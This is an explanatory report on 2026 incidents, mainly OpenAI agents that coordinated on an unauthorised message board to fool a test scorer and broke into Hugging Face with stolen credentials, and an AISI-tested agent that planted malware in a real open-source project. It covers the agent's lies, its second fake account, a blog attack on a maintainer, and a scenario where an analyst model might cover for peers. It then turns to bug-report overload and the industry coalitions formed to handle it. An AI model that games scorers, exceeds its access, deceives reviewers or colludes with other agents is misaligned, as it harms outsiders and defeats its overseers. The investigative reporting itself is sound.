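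The test contributed to the misbehaviour. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, because the flaw does not let anyone in. The benchmark's developers did not intend this. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had one of these impossible tasks. AISI suspected the same effect in its own test. Impossible tasks cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since an agent can instead report that the task is impossible.

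The agents' attack on Hugging Face grew out of an attempt to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. In the first public account, OpenAI and Hugging Face had concluded that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to their tasks. But according to the summary that Greenblatt posted, within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat, a method of working out the correct flag for any task. They did not trust it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked.

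As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they worked out on the first night. If so, they attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test.

The investigators had an AI agent label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. Asked to choose one main motive for each, the labelling agent chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The first public account was therefore true but incomplete. A company that believed the agents only wanted answers might try to prevent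 a repeat by storing the answers more securely, but the agents would still have had a reason to look for the scorer.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent declined to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

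The investigation also adds to the account of how the attack ended. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that some external process killed them, but do not know what it was, and nobody has publicly explained it. Activity had already dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and Hugging Face's own logs show the same pattern. OpenAI had credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity, but most of the attackers were gone before the lockout.

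### An AI model as analyst

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators checked what they could, but had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement.

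The analysis agents made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left out a large amount of data when drawing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk described this to a reporter as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make the deception clear. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

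A more serious possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol misled the investigators on purpose. Other copies of it had just cooperated with hundreds of agents in work they knew was forbidden, and the analysts were reading the records of that cooperation. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

It is hard to predict which way these weaknesses would bias the results. A model protecting other agents would understate how many took part or hid what they were doing, but the investigators also worry that the analysis exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were. Using a different developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check on both problems. The investigators could have chosen an open-weight model like the one Hugging Face used, though they would have needed OpenAI's permission to run it on the transcripts.

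Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that without AI, an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### How independent was it?

The main public criticism was that OpenAI controlled the terms. The Indian Express called the 91-page report the most comprehensive account of the incident so far, but objected that OpenAI had limited the investigation to the week of the attack and a few days on its premises, although the episode lasted two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the two months in less depth. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident, and that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do so. They called for a federal body that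 could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could work with outside experts such as METR.

OpenAI's control extended to the report's text. It had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. It removed various figures and some details of how the internal model was trained and used. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the private version. OpenAI commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made changes in response.

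Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry, because a company could not refuse the next inquiry.

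The outside researchers defend the arrangement by arguing that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived, so they could question the staff working on the incident and ask for data while those staff were still collecting it. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back after their drafts pointed out gaps. They consider this an excellent precedent for third-party investigations.

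The six days at OpenAI compare fairly well with METR's other work from the same period. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. OpenAI gave outsiders more time later in the year. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that METR was investigating Anthropic's own incidents by October. Both companies had also promised to host evaluators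 on a more permanent basis, but they still had considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

This is a good precedent for access but a weaker one for independence, because the second and third visits depended on OpenAI's permission. A less cooperative company could have ended access after two days, and the public could not have learned what the other 70 per cent of the activity contained.

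### Which findings hold up

These questions matter outside the research community because politicians are already using the results. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

The scale of the communication is the most secure finding. It rests mainly on the board, where anyone with the data can count the messages and check the 93 exact matches without trusting GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol decided which agents counted as taking part, but it would have to be very wrong to change the overall picture. Logs from Hugging Face, a separate company, also show activity peaking on 11 July. OpenAI's right to redact casts little doubt on either number, because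 a company redacting to protect its reputation would be unlikely to leave them in.

The revised motive is probably right, but the exact percentages given for it deserve little weight because they come from an AI agent's labels, which the investigators did not have time to inspect carefully. The stronger evidence is that the agents had spent two days on the board working out how to fool the scorer before the attack began, and already had a way to produce the flags. The report's descriptions of the agents' attitudes, such as their readiness to help each other or their ethical hesitation, are less certain because they depend more on which passages the analysis agents selected.

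The criticism of the scope does not undermine these findings, but it does mean the most important question for preventing a repeat is still open. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that models were being trained while such a board was active, and that this created a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. This is plausible, and METR's proposed searches of training data and ablation tests could check it, but no outsider has had the access to run them.

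OpenAI's remedies are also difficult to judge without that work. On the day the investigators' report came out, the company published plans to strengthen its security and incident response. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If training taught the models to look for each other and cheat together, stronger barriers would contain the behaviour without removing it.

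The question of a wider pattern was also outside the investigation's scope, but it soon became more pressing. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitoring or other restrictions, according to an Axios report summarised in Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). For most of these cases, the results are not public and no tangible harm is known. Investigating a single incident took six days and cost $400,000, so outside investigators could examine only a tiny fraction of the cases this closely.

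## What do open-source maintainers do when an AI agent targets their project?

The investigators at OpenAI could read transcripts and question staff. A maintainer who receives a harmful contribution from an AI agent has only the proposed code, the public discussion beneath it and whatever time they can spare, and may not know that the contributor is an AI. Volunteers dealt with such agents in two well-documented cases in 2026. In February, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. In July, an agent in AISI's test tried to slip malware into myNetwork.

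### How a student caught the malware in myNetwork

AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms related to the fictional network. Coincidental matches led it to two real developers who had nothing to do with the test. Gooding, who analysed AISI's technical report in *UK Cyber Test* for the security company Socket, writes that the agent wrongly expected a machine in the simulated network to install the next version of myNetwork. So it sent the project a bug fix with malware hidden inside.

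Demir came across the project by chance. Reuters reports that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships that summer and was looking for software to improve so that employers would see activity on his GitHub profile. Accounts differ on what he noticed first. SC Media (2026) reports that he began with the pull request and, while investigating it, found another trap in a bug report on a different project by the same developer, where the agent had hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. Gooding reports that Demir first recognised the instructions in the bug report, then tested the code and warned the maintainer.

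Demir ran the suspect code in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The agent could briefly run commands inside the container, but it did not break out or obtain any credentials. Without the container, Demir might have become the first victim of the attack he was trying to report.

The agent denied the accusation, edited its earlier posts and claimed the malware was left over from private testing. It also used its second account, in the name of a German engineer, to endorse the change, and timed the comments so that the two accounts would seem unrelated. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate the code. Its evaluation confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his accusation. He did not know that the agent also ran on a Claude model.

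The test in the container was better evidence than anything in the discussion. Anyone can open a second account, so two users who vouch for a change may be one person or, as here, one agent. A clean test result would have been weaker evidence than the result they got, because the agent had designed the malware not to run during a project's automated checks.

The agent also pressured the maintainer in private, sending five messages under invented names through a file-transfer service. Two carried malware, and the others urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened them. The maintainer eventually closed the pull request "for security reasons".

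### When did Demir and the maintainer learn the truth?

The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before AISI's monitoring detected them. After stopping the tests, AISI suspended access to four models across the institute, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. It also contacted GitHub, the models' developers and other affected people. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted as a comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), AISI also contacted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber coordination centre, and CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards.

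Demir and the maintainer had practical reasons to want this information quickly. Demir had run the attacker's code, and the maintainer may have opened its files. Both had also dealt with what looked like a determined criminal who might return, but AISI had already shut the agent down.

AISI told both Demir and the maintainer, probably between 28 July and 4 August. The institute's account, published on 4 August, refers in the past tense to the work with GitHub to notify users. SC Media also lists the two among the people AISI contacted, but neither SC Media nor Reuters gives the day.

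Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, warns that other organisations may have no comparable process for telling outsiders what their agents have done. Demir and the maintainer were fortunate that the operator had one, because the agent had concealed its origin and they had no obvious way to find out who was running it.

AISI's first account did not identify the project or Demir, who appears in the technical report as "PERSON_C". Reuters named him on 20 August. By then, to protect other users, AISI and GitHub had removed material the agents left behind. That may be why Reuters checked his story against archived copies of the discussion. Evidence from outside the AI companies was useful at the time. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, a few days before AISI disclosed its own, were publicity stunts.

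The inquiry into the agent's reasons continued after publication. Anthropic said it planned an alignment assessment of AISI's transcripts, adding to its earlier assessment of four other incidents. It has otherwise said little about the case. In a later version of the Reuters story, carried in Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI care încerca să saboteze*, the company pointed to its earlier statement that AISI had tested the model under "deliberately permissive conditions" unlike those of any product it sells.

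The conditions were permissive. Schneier read the prompt, which AISI published, and concluded that the models had found loopholes in their rules without breaking any. AISI acknowledges that it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their use of the internet. It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. This makes the institute partly responsible for the attack, but it offers maintainers little reassurance, because most people who run agents will write less careful prompts than a government laboratory.

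Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, but that total alone does not show that it is far more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that this is a count, not a rate, and that AISI has not established that the two models faced the same conditions. AISI's figures allow a rough comparison, with Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The gap is still large, but the faulty prompt affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, and a few connected chains of behaviour account for most of the actions.

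### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Willison (2026) describes the submission as clearly AI-generated. An agent named MJ Rathbun wrote it, running on OpenClaw, a newly released program for operating autonomous agents. Shambaugh closed the pull request, a step he considered routine. The agent replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that accused him by name of prejudice.

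In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for his decision. First, matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new code contribution, to limit the work of its volunteers. Second, the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent more time describing it and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent writing the code himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. An AI agent could not benefit from the project's effort to teach and keep new members.

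The maintainers later discussed the change on its merits and decided they would not have accepted it from anyone, because the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on those grounds at the start. A technical reason might have given the agent less to complain about, but maintainers would then have to review every AI contribution in full before rejecting it, and matplotlib adopted its rule to spare them that work. The developer's blog jmason.ie (2026) defends the broader principle that maintainers need not accept every contribution and should have leeway to run projects by their own judgement.

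Shambaugh responded to the attack by publishing his own account and speaking to reporters. He also asked readers to chart when the agent was active on GitHub, since the pattern might reveal how it operated. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post but not to his reply or the full GitHub discussion. He doesn't blame these commenters, because checking every claim in a well-written attack takes far more effort than reading it.

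Shambaugh then had to correct a second false account of himself after Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article containing quotations he had never written. He guessed that the journalists had used an AI tool that made up plausible quotations because it could not open his blog, which he had set to block such tools. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

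The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post in the Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see if it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after it published the attack.

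This set-up would have made a full investigation of the matplotlib case difficult. No single model provider could have reconstructed what the agent did, and matplotlib's maintainers did not know whom to ask. AISI, by contrast, had all the transcripts of its own agents and could stop them within an hour.

It also remains uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh argued that this made little difference. Even if a human had requested the attack, the agent had complied, and one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. A commenter replied that it makes a great deal of difference, because operators can disguise deliberate harassment as a software error. The commenter is right about blame, but in both cases the person under attack immediately has to answer the false claims and find somebody who can switch the agent off.

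Open-source projects can do little to punish the people who run AI agents. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* imagines agents writing articles or taking exams on behalf of actuaries, and supposes that the profession would soon identify and discipline the people behind them. Unlike a profession, which knows who its members are, an open-source project accepts work from strangers, so it can usually only reject the work or ask the hosting site to suspend an account.

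### Gatekeeper, witness, reporter and target

People played four roles in these cases. A gatekeeper decides whether a change enters the project, a witness tests claims and keeps evidence, a public reporter warns others, and a target is someone the agent tries to deceive or discredit.

| Role | myNetwork | matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The maintainer | Shambaugh |
| Witness | Demir, who tested the code; AISI, which had the transcripts | Shambaugh, who documented the exchange |
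| Public reporter | Demir on the project's page; later AISI and Reuters | Shambaugh on his blog |
| Target | Two developers, then Demir | Shambaugh |

Shambaugh had to do everything himself, which weakened his position. A reader who saw only the agent's post could take the dispute for a quarrel between a contributor and a gatekeeper with something to hide. In the myNetwork case, the warning came from Demir, an outsider with no stake in whether the project accepted the change. The agent began to discredit him once he spoke up, but the maintainer could weigh his findings against the agent's assurances, and AISI could later confirm from its own records that Demir had been right.

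A witness has to save evidence early, including copies of the original code and messages, which are harder for an agent to change. The agent in the myNetwork case edited its posts and rewrote the history of its proposed change, so anyone who arrived late would have seen a contribution that looked harmless and an accusation that seemed unreasonable. Willison (2026), describing the timeline in AISI's technical report, notes that the agent also planned its second account's comment to look like independent feedback. Maintainers commonly judge a stranger's contribution by the contributor's history and what other users think of it, and Gooding points out that an agent can now produce both.

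Maintainers can adopt a rule like matplotlib's, which requires a person to take part in every contribution, but it only works against agents they can recognise. MJ Rathbun did little to hide that it was an AI. The agent that attacked myNetwork posed as two humans, so such a rule would probably not have stopped it. Careful inspection of the code works against both agents, but takes maintainers much more time.

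### Did human review work?

AISI credits human judgement and standard good practice with stopping the worst outcomes, but says several cases were close calls because nothing more reliable than human vigilance stood in the way. Press accounts differ on whose vigilance it was. Scientific American reports that the targeted maintainer rejected the code. The Hacker News credits a human who read the code and publicly raised the alarm, a reference to Demir.

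The project's normal review was good enough if the maintainer would have found the malware anyway. Otherwise, its users' safety depended on a student who was looking for something to put on his CV. Reuters' account suggests that Demir's warning mattered, since the maintainer agreed with him only after the argument, but this is an inference because Reuters could not reach the maintainer.

Accepting the change would have endangered other developers working on myNetwork and anyone who later downloaded its installer. AISI's monitoring offered some further protection, because staff found the pull request soon after the alert on 28 July and could have warned the project to withdraw a compromised version. But they could not have helped anyone who had already installed it.

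GitHub's automatic defences slowed the agents down but didn't stop them. The myNetwork attacker first tried to register through Tor and failed a test meant to block automated sign-ups, but it got in by another route. In a separate run, GitHub suspended an account that several agents shared, and one of them appealed the suspension, pretending to be human.

Another incident suggests what can happen without a human reviewer. In one of the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. Nobody had to approve the upload, and the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. The comparison is imperfect because automated scanners installed the package, and a project's users might have behaved differently. Still, the incident gives some support to the idea that a human reviewer, even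 one who needs help, is better than none.

The myNetwork case is a single attempt to get malicious code past a maintainer, so it cannot show how often review succeeds. It became public because AISI recorded what its agent did and chose to publish. An agent whose operator keeps no records could succeed without anyone learning of it. Human attackers have deceived maintainers before, most famously in the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a specialist in such attacks, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase their scale. One agent spent a day and a half on myNetwork. Gooding expects that projects already short of time would struggle if agents targeted many of them at once in the same way. By then, many maintainers were also dealing with a flood of reports of bugs found by AI.

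Even when review succeeds, it takes up maintainers' time. *Incident 1633* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as the parties allegedly harmed, although it repeats AISI's finding that no real-world harm resulted. The database also includes the earlier attack on Shambaugh. In both cases, volunteers lost time to an experiment they had not agreed to join. Operators could prevent much of this work by restricting what their agents can access. AISI no longer grants internet access by default, and its staff must now justify it.

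## How do maintainers cope when AI finds bugs faster than they can fix them?

Few maintainers have faced an agent like the one that attacked myNetwork, but by the summer of 2026 many were receiving more reports of security flaws than they could handle. AI models had become much better at finding flaws, and many companies and researchers were running them on the same widely used programs. Although no single accident caused the problem, the response resembled a rapid collaboration. By late June, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, which all had a part in the myNetwork inquiry, had joined a coalition to deal with the reports. As in that inquiry, nobody had everything the work required. AI companies have the models that find the flaws, and the banks and technology firms that rely on open-source code have money and engineers.

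### From junk to valid reports

Maintainers were complaining about AI-assisted bug reports by the spring of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine, mainly because the reports were poor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, says that changed in the spring of 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a restricted programme that used its new model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. OpenAI followed with similar programmes. The reports improved so much that Stenberg came to see the value of AI tools for finding flaws.

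Better reports created more work for maintainers. A maintainer can close a worthless report once they recognise it, but a valid one needs a fix, tests and a new release. OpenSSL, whose code encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70 by August. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 reports in the project's first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that about 75 per cent of them contained something worth looking at. Craig-Wood also had to wait three to four weeks for GitHub to assign each flaw its standard identifier, which used to take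 two or three days.

### Where the findings pile up

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures from the first version, dated 22 May. In June, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited those figures alongside Anthropic's total of 23,019 findings. The latest count is dated 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

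| | May–June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported roughly 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

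Many findings are delayed before they reach a maintainer. Anthropic passes some to six outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94 per cent. That rate may not hold for the other 31,000 or so findings, since Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones. The confirmed flaws had led to only 1,862 reports. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws remain unreported because its capacity is limited.

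Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. It has now sent almost two thirds of its reports this way, which leaves maintainers to weed out any false alarms. They have replied to about 71 per cent of all the reports, so they are at least reading most of them. The longer delay comes between the reply and the fix.

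Anthropic has also added to the duplicates. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), three of its November totals were lower than in October, mainly because the company discovered that many flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. Dozens of companies working separately will report the same flaw twice far more often than a single company with paid reviewers.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches in the first count "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The Atlantic Council found published details for only 27 of 1,611 entries. Anthropic's first Glasswing update offered a reasonable defence, which was that the software industry normally keeps a flaw private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch. Those delays no longer explain the figures, because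 even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those early reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some of these will be duplicates or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

Outsiders can now check a little more, because Anthropic publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its report on each finding. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that the company has not altered the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic did not update this record between 22 May and late August.

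The Atlantic Council wants AI companies to do more to support the open-source projects they scan. It warns them against using these projects as test beds for their own benefit, or using the flaws they find as leverage to sell contracts. In March, seven companies including Anthropic and OpenAI provided $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with reports of flaws, which the council calls a genuine start.

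### A report's route through Akrites

On 25 June, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites with about 20 companies and organisations to give maintainers a single partner to deal with. The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* (Akrites, 2026), argues that when dozens of companies scan the same library and each files a report, they overwhelm its maintainers. According to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), each member must lend Akrites one to ten engineers and pay a fee.

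Suppose an engineer at a bank that belongs to Akrites uses an AI model to find a flaw in a library that reads image files. She sends Akrites a report, a demonstration of the attack and a patch, as Akrites requires. The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* explains that only the team assigned to the case can see the report at first. Akrites' engineers rank the report using the members' priority lists. They check that the demonstration works and test the patch, then use an AI model to look for duplicate reports and combine them.

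The engineers then set an embargo that follows the library's policy and submit the patch to its maintainer for review. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainer has accepted the patch and the embargo has ended. If the library has no active maintainer, Akrites plans to release the fix itself. This could happen often. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, estimates that 16 to 40 per cent of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use.

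Requiring a patch makes the finder do some of the work that would otherwise fall to a volunteer. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for maintainers and researchers, likewise asks people who report flaws to include patches and demonstrations. But the maintainer still has to read the patch and make sure it breaks nothing else. Robinson wants Akrites to turn tens of thousands of reports into dozens or even hundreds of patches a day. Many of those patches will have to wait unless maintainers get more help reviewing them. Akrites could also become a bottleneck. A specialist at the security company Black Duck, quoted by ReversingLabs, warns that a central body works only if its capacity to respond grows as fast as the number of reports.

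By August, Robinson had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates. Experts from the member organisations had not yet tested the platform's security, and he expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did, and no published count of the patches it has delivered.

Patrick Garrity, who studies vulnerabilities at the security company VulnCheck, told Infosecurity Magazine that it is much easier to start and promote a community project than to coordinate disclosure on a large scale. He wants to see public evidence of the flaws a project has handled. VulnCheck had not joined any of the new coalitions. Akrites promises in its letter to measure success by how many patches users install, which is an even harder test. Robinson also fears that interest will fade. He recalls that after earlier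 emergencies such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, everyone got together, fixed things and moved on.

### Who gets the fix first?

Akrites had competition from the start. Companies announced at least five large projects of this kind within about two months, including Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. In July the American government announced Gold Eagle, a programme to build a clearinghouse for software flaws. Several of these efforts serve their members or customers first.

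The Athena coalition began when two large American banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, approached Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software. Using AI models, the banks had found more flaws in open-source packages than they could fix. Athena's members now pool such findings. Chainguard patches the flaws privately and gives members corrected versions before public disclosure. Members that run networks or security services also add temporary protections, which can help when no clean patch exists yet. Finally, the coalition coordinates disclosure to the original projects. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said Athena had processed more than 40,000 flaws by early July and rated 42 per cent of them critical or high in severity, but he did not say how many it had fixed.

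This order raises a question of fairness, because Athena's members run the corrected version while everyone else runs the vulnerable one, including small companies, hospitals and perhaps the volunteers who wrote the code. The banks can reply that they found the flaws and helped to organise the repairs, and that an attack on a major bank would hurt many people who are not members. This reply gets weaker the longer non-members have to wait. A delay of a few days may be fair, since nobody else was going to write the fixes, but a delay of months would leave the public exposed to flaws that a growing number of companies know about. Akrites' letter, which Chainguard also signed, warns that each additional party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely.

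Mehran Farimani, chief executive of RapidFort, a security company and Akrites member, argues against responding to the crisis by fragmenting open source behind "proprietary walls". Akrites sends its fixes back to the original project, where everyone can get them, which avoids the most obvious unfairness. Its members still have some advantage because they influence which flaws it handles first. Reports from Athena and similar coalitions will also take priority.

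The case for serving paying customers is stronger when they need fixes for old versions. Companies often use the same version of a program for years because an upgrade might break something, and volunteer maintainers have no duty to support it. Lightwell, a project of IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, writes patches for the exact versions its customers run and coordinates them with the original project. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it. In August, IBM said it would offer part of the service free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large nongovernmental organisations. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) lets banks share the cost of similar work. Its pilot patched old versions of four important Java frameworks and tested the process with three banks. At first, OSERA released some of the fixes only to members.

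The $5 billion for Lightwell is 400 times the $12.5 million in grants intended to help maintainers. The sums pay for different things, but the gap suggests that companies are much readier to fund protection for their own systems than the maintainers who have to review every fix.

### Does an embargo still buy time?

Akrites and Athena both rely on keeping flaws secret until a fix is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, doubts that this still works. On 11 August, OCaml's security team received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a library for web software, that could let an attacker read files outside the folder a server was supposed to share. The maintainers published the fix for review on 14 August and released the corrected version on 20 August, according to the timeline in CIRCL's *Path traversal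 in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026).

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that his web server received probes for this kind of flaw within minutes of the fix appearing for review. He concluded that automated watchers were reading public code changes. He also found that his AI agents could discover the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about, so attackers could have found it before any patch was public. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

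The probes are weaker evidence than the experiment. Automated scanners try this kind of attack on web servers all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence, although Madhavapeddy says the pattern matched. The experiment shows that a vague hint can be enough to find a flaw, which makes a small leak from an embargo much more dangerous than it used to be. But it is a single case, and the person who ran it knew there was a flaw to find.

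AI also gives users less time to install a fix. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

When Akrites launched, Jonathan Corbet, a Linux developer and journalist, made a related objection. He argued that a flaw AI models can find is no longer a secret, and that treating it as a secret may only delay the fix. One developer replied that once the easy flaws are gone, even a leading model needs guidance from someone who knows the project. Another thought a short period of secrecy was useful because it lets maintainers look for similar flaws before attackers do. Stanley (2026), summing up an earlier debate on a security mailing list, added that public AI services are slow and expensive, so calling a flaw easy to find with AI may mean little more than that anyone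 with enough time and money could find it.

Robinson estimates that about 30 per cent of the reports sent to Akrites described a flaw that somebody had already reported. If that is right, it supports Corbet, because many flaws evidently have more than one finder, and some finders will not report them. But most of the reports were not duplicates, so an embargo may still keep many flaws secret for a while. The estimate is only rough evidence, because it leaves out people who find flaws but do not report them, and some people may have reported the same flaw twice.

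Some maintainers have already changed their habits. Stanley still advises his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using public AI services to write fixes for undisclosed flaws. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, explains that researchers did maintainers a favour by reporting flaws privately, and could expect a prompt response and public credit in return. If other people can find the same flaw with the same tools, the researcher's silence is worth less, and maintainers have less reason to put the report ahead of their other work.

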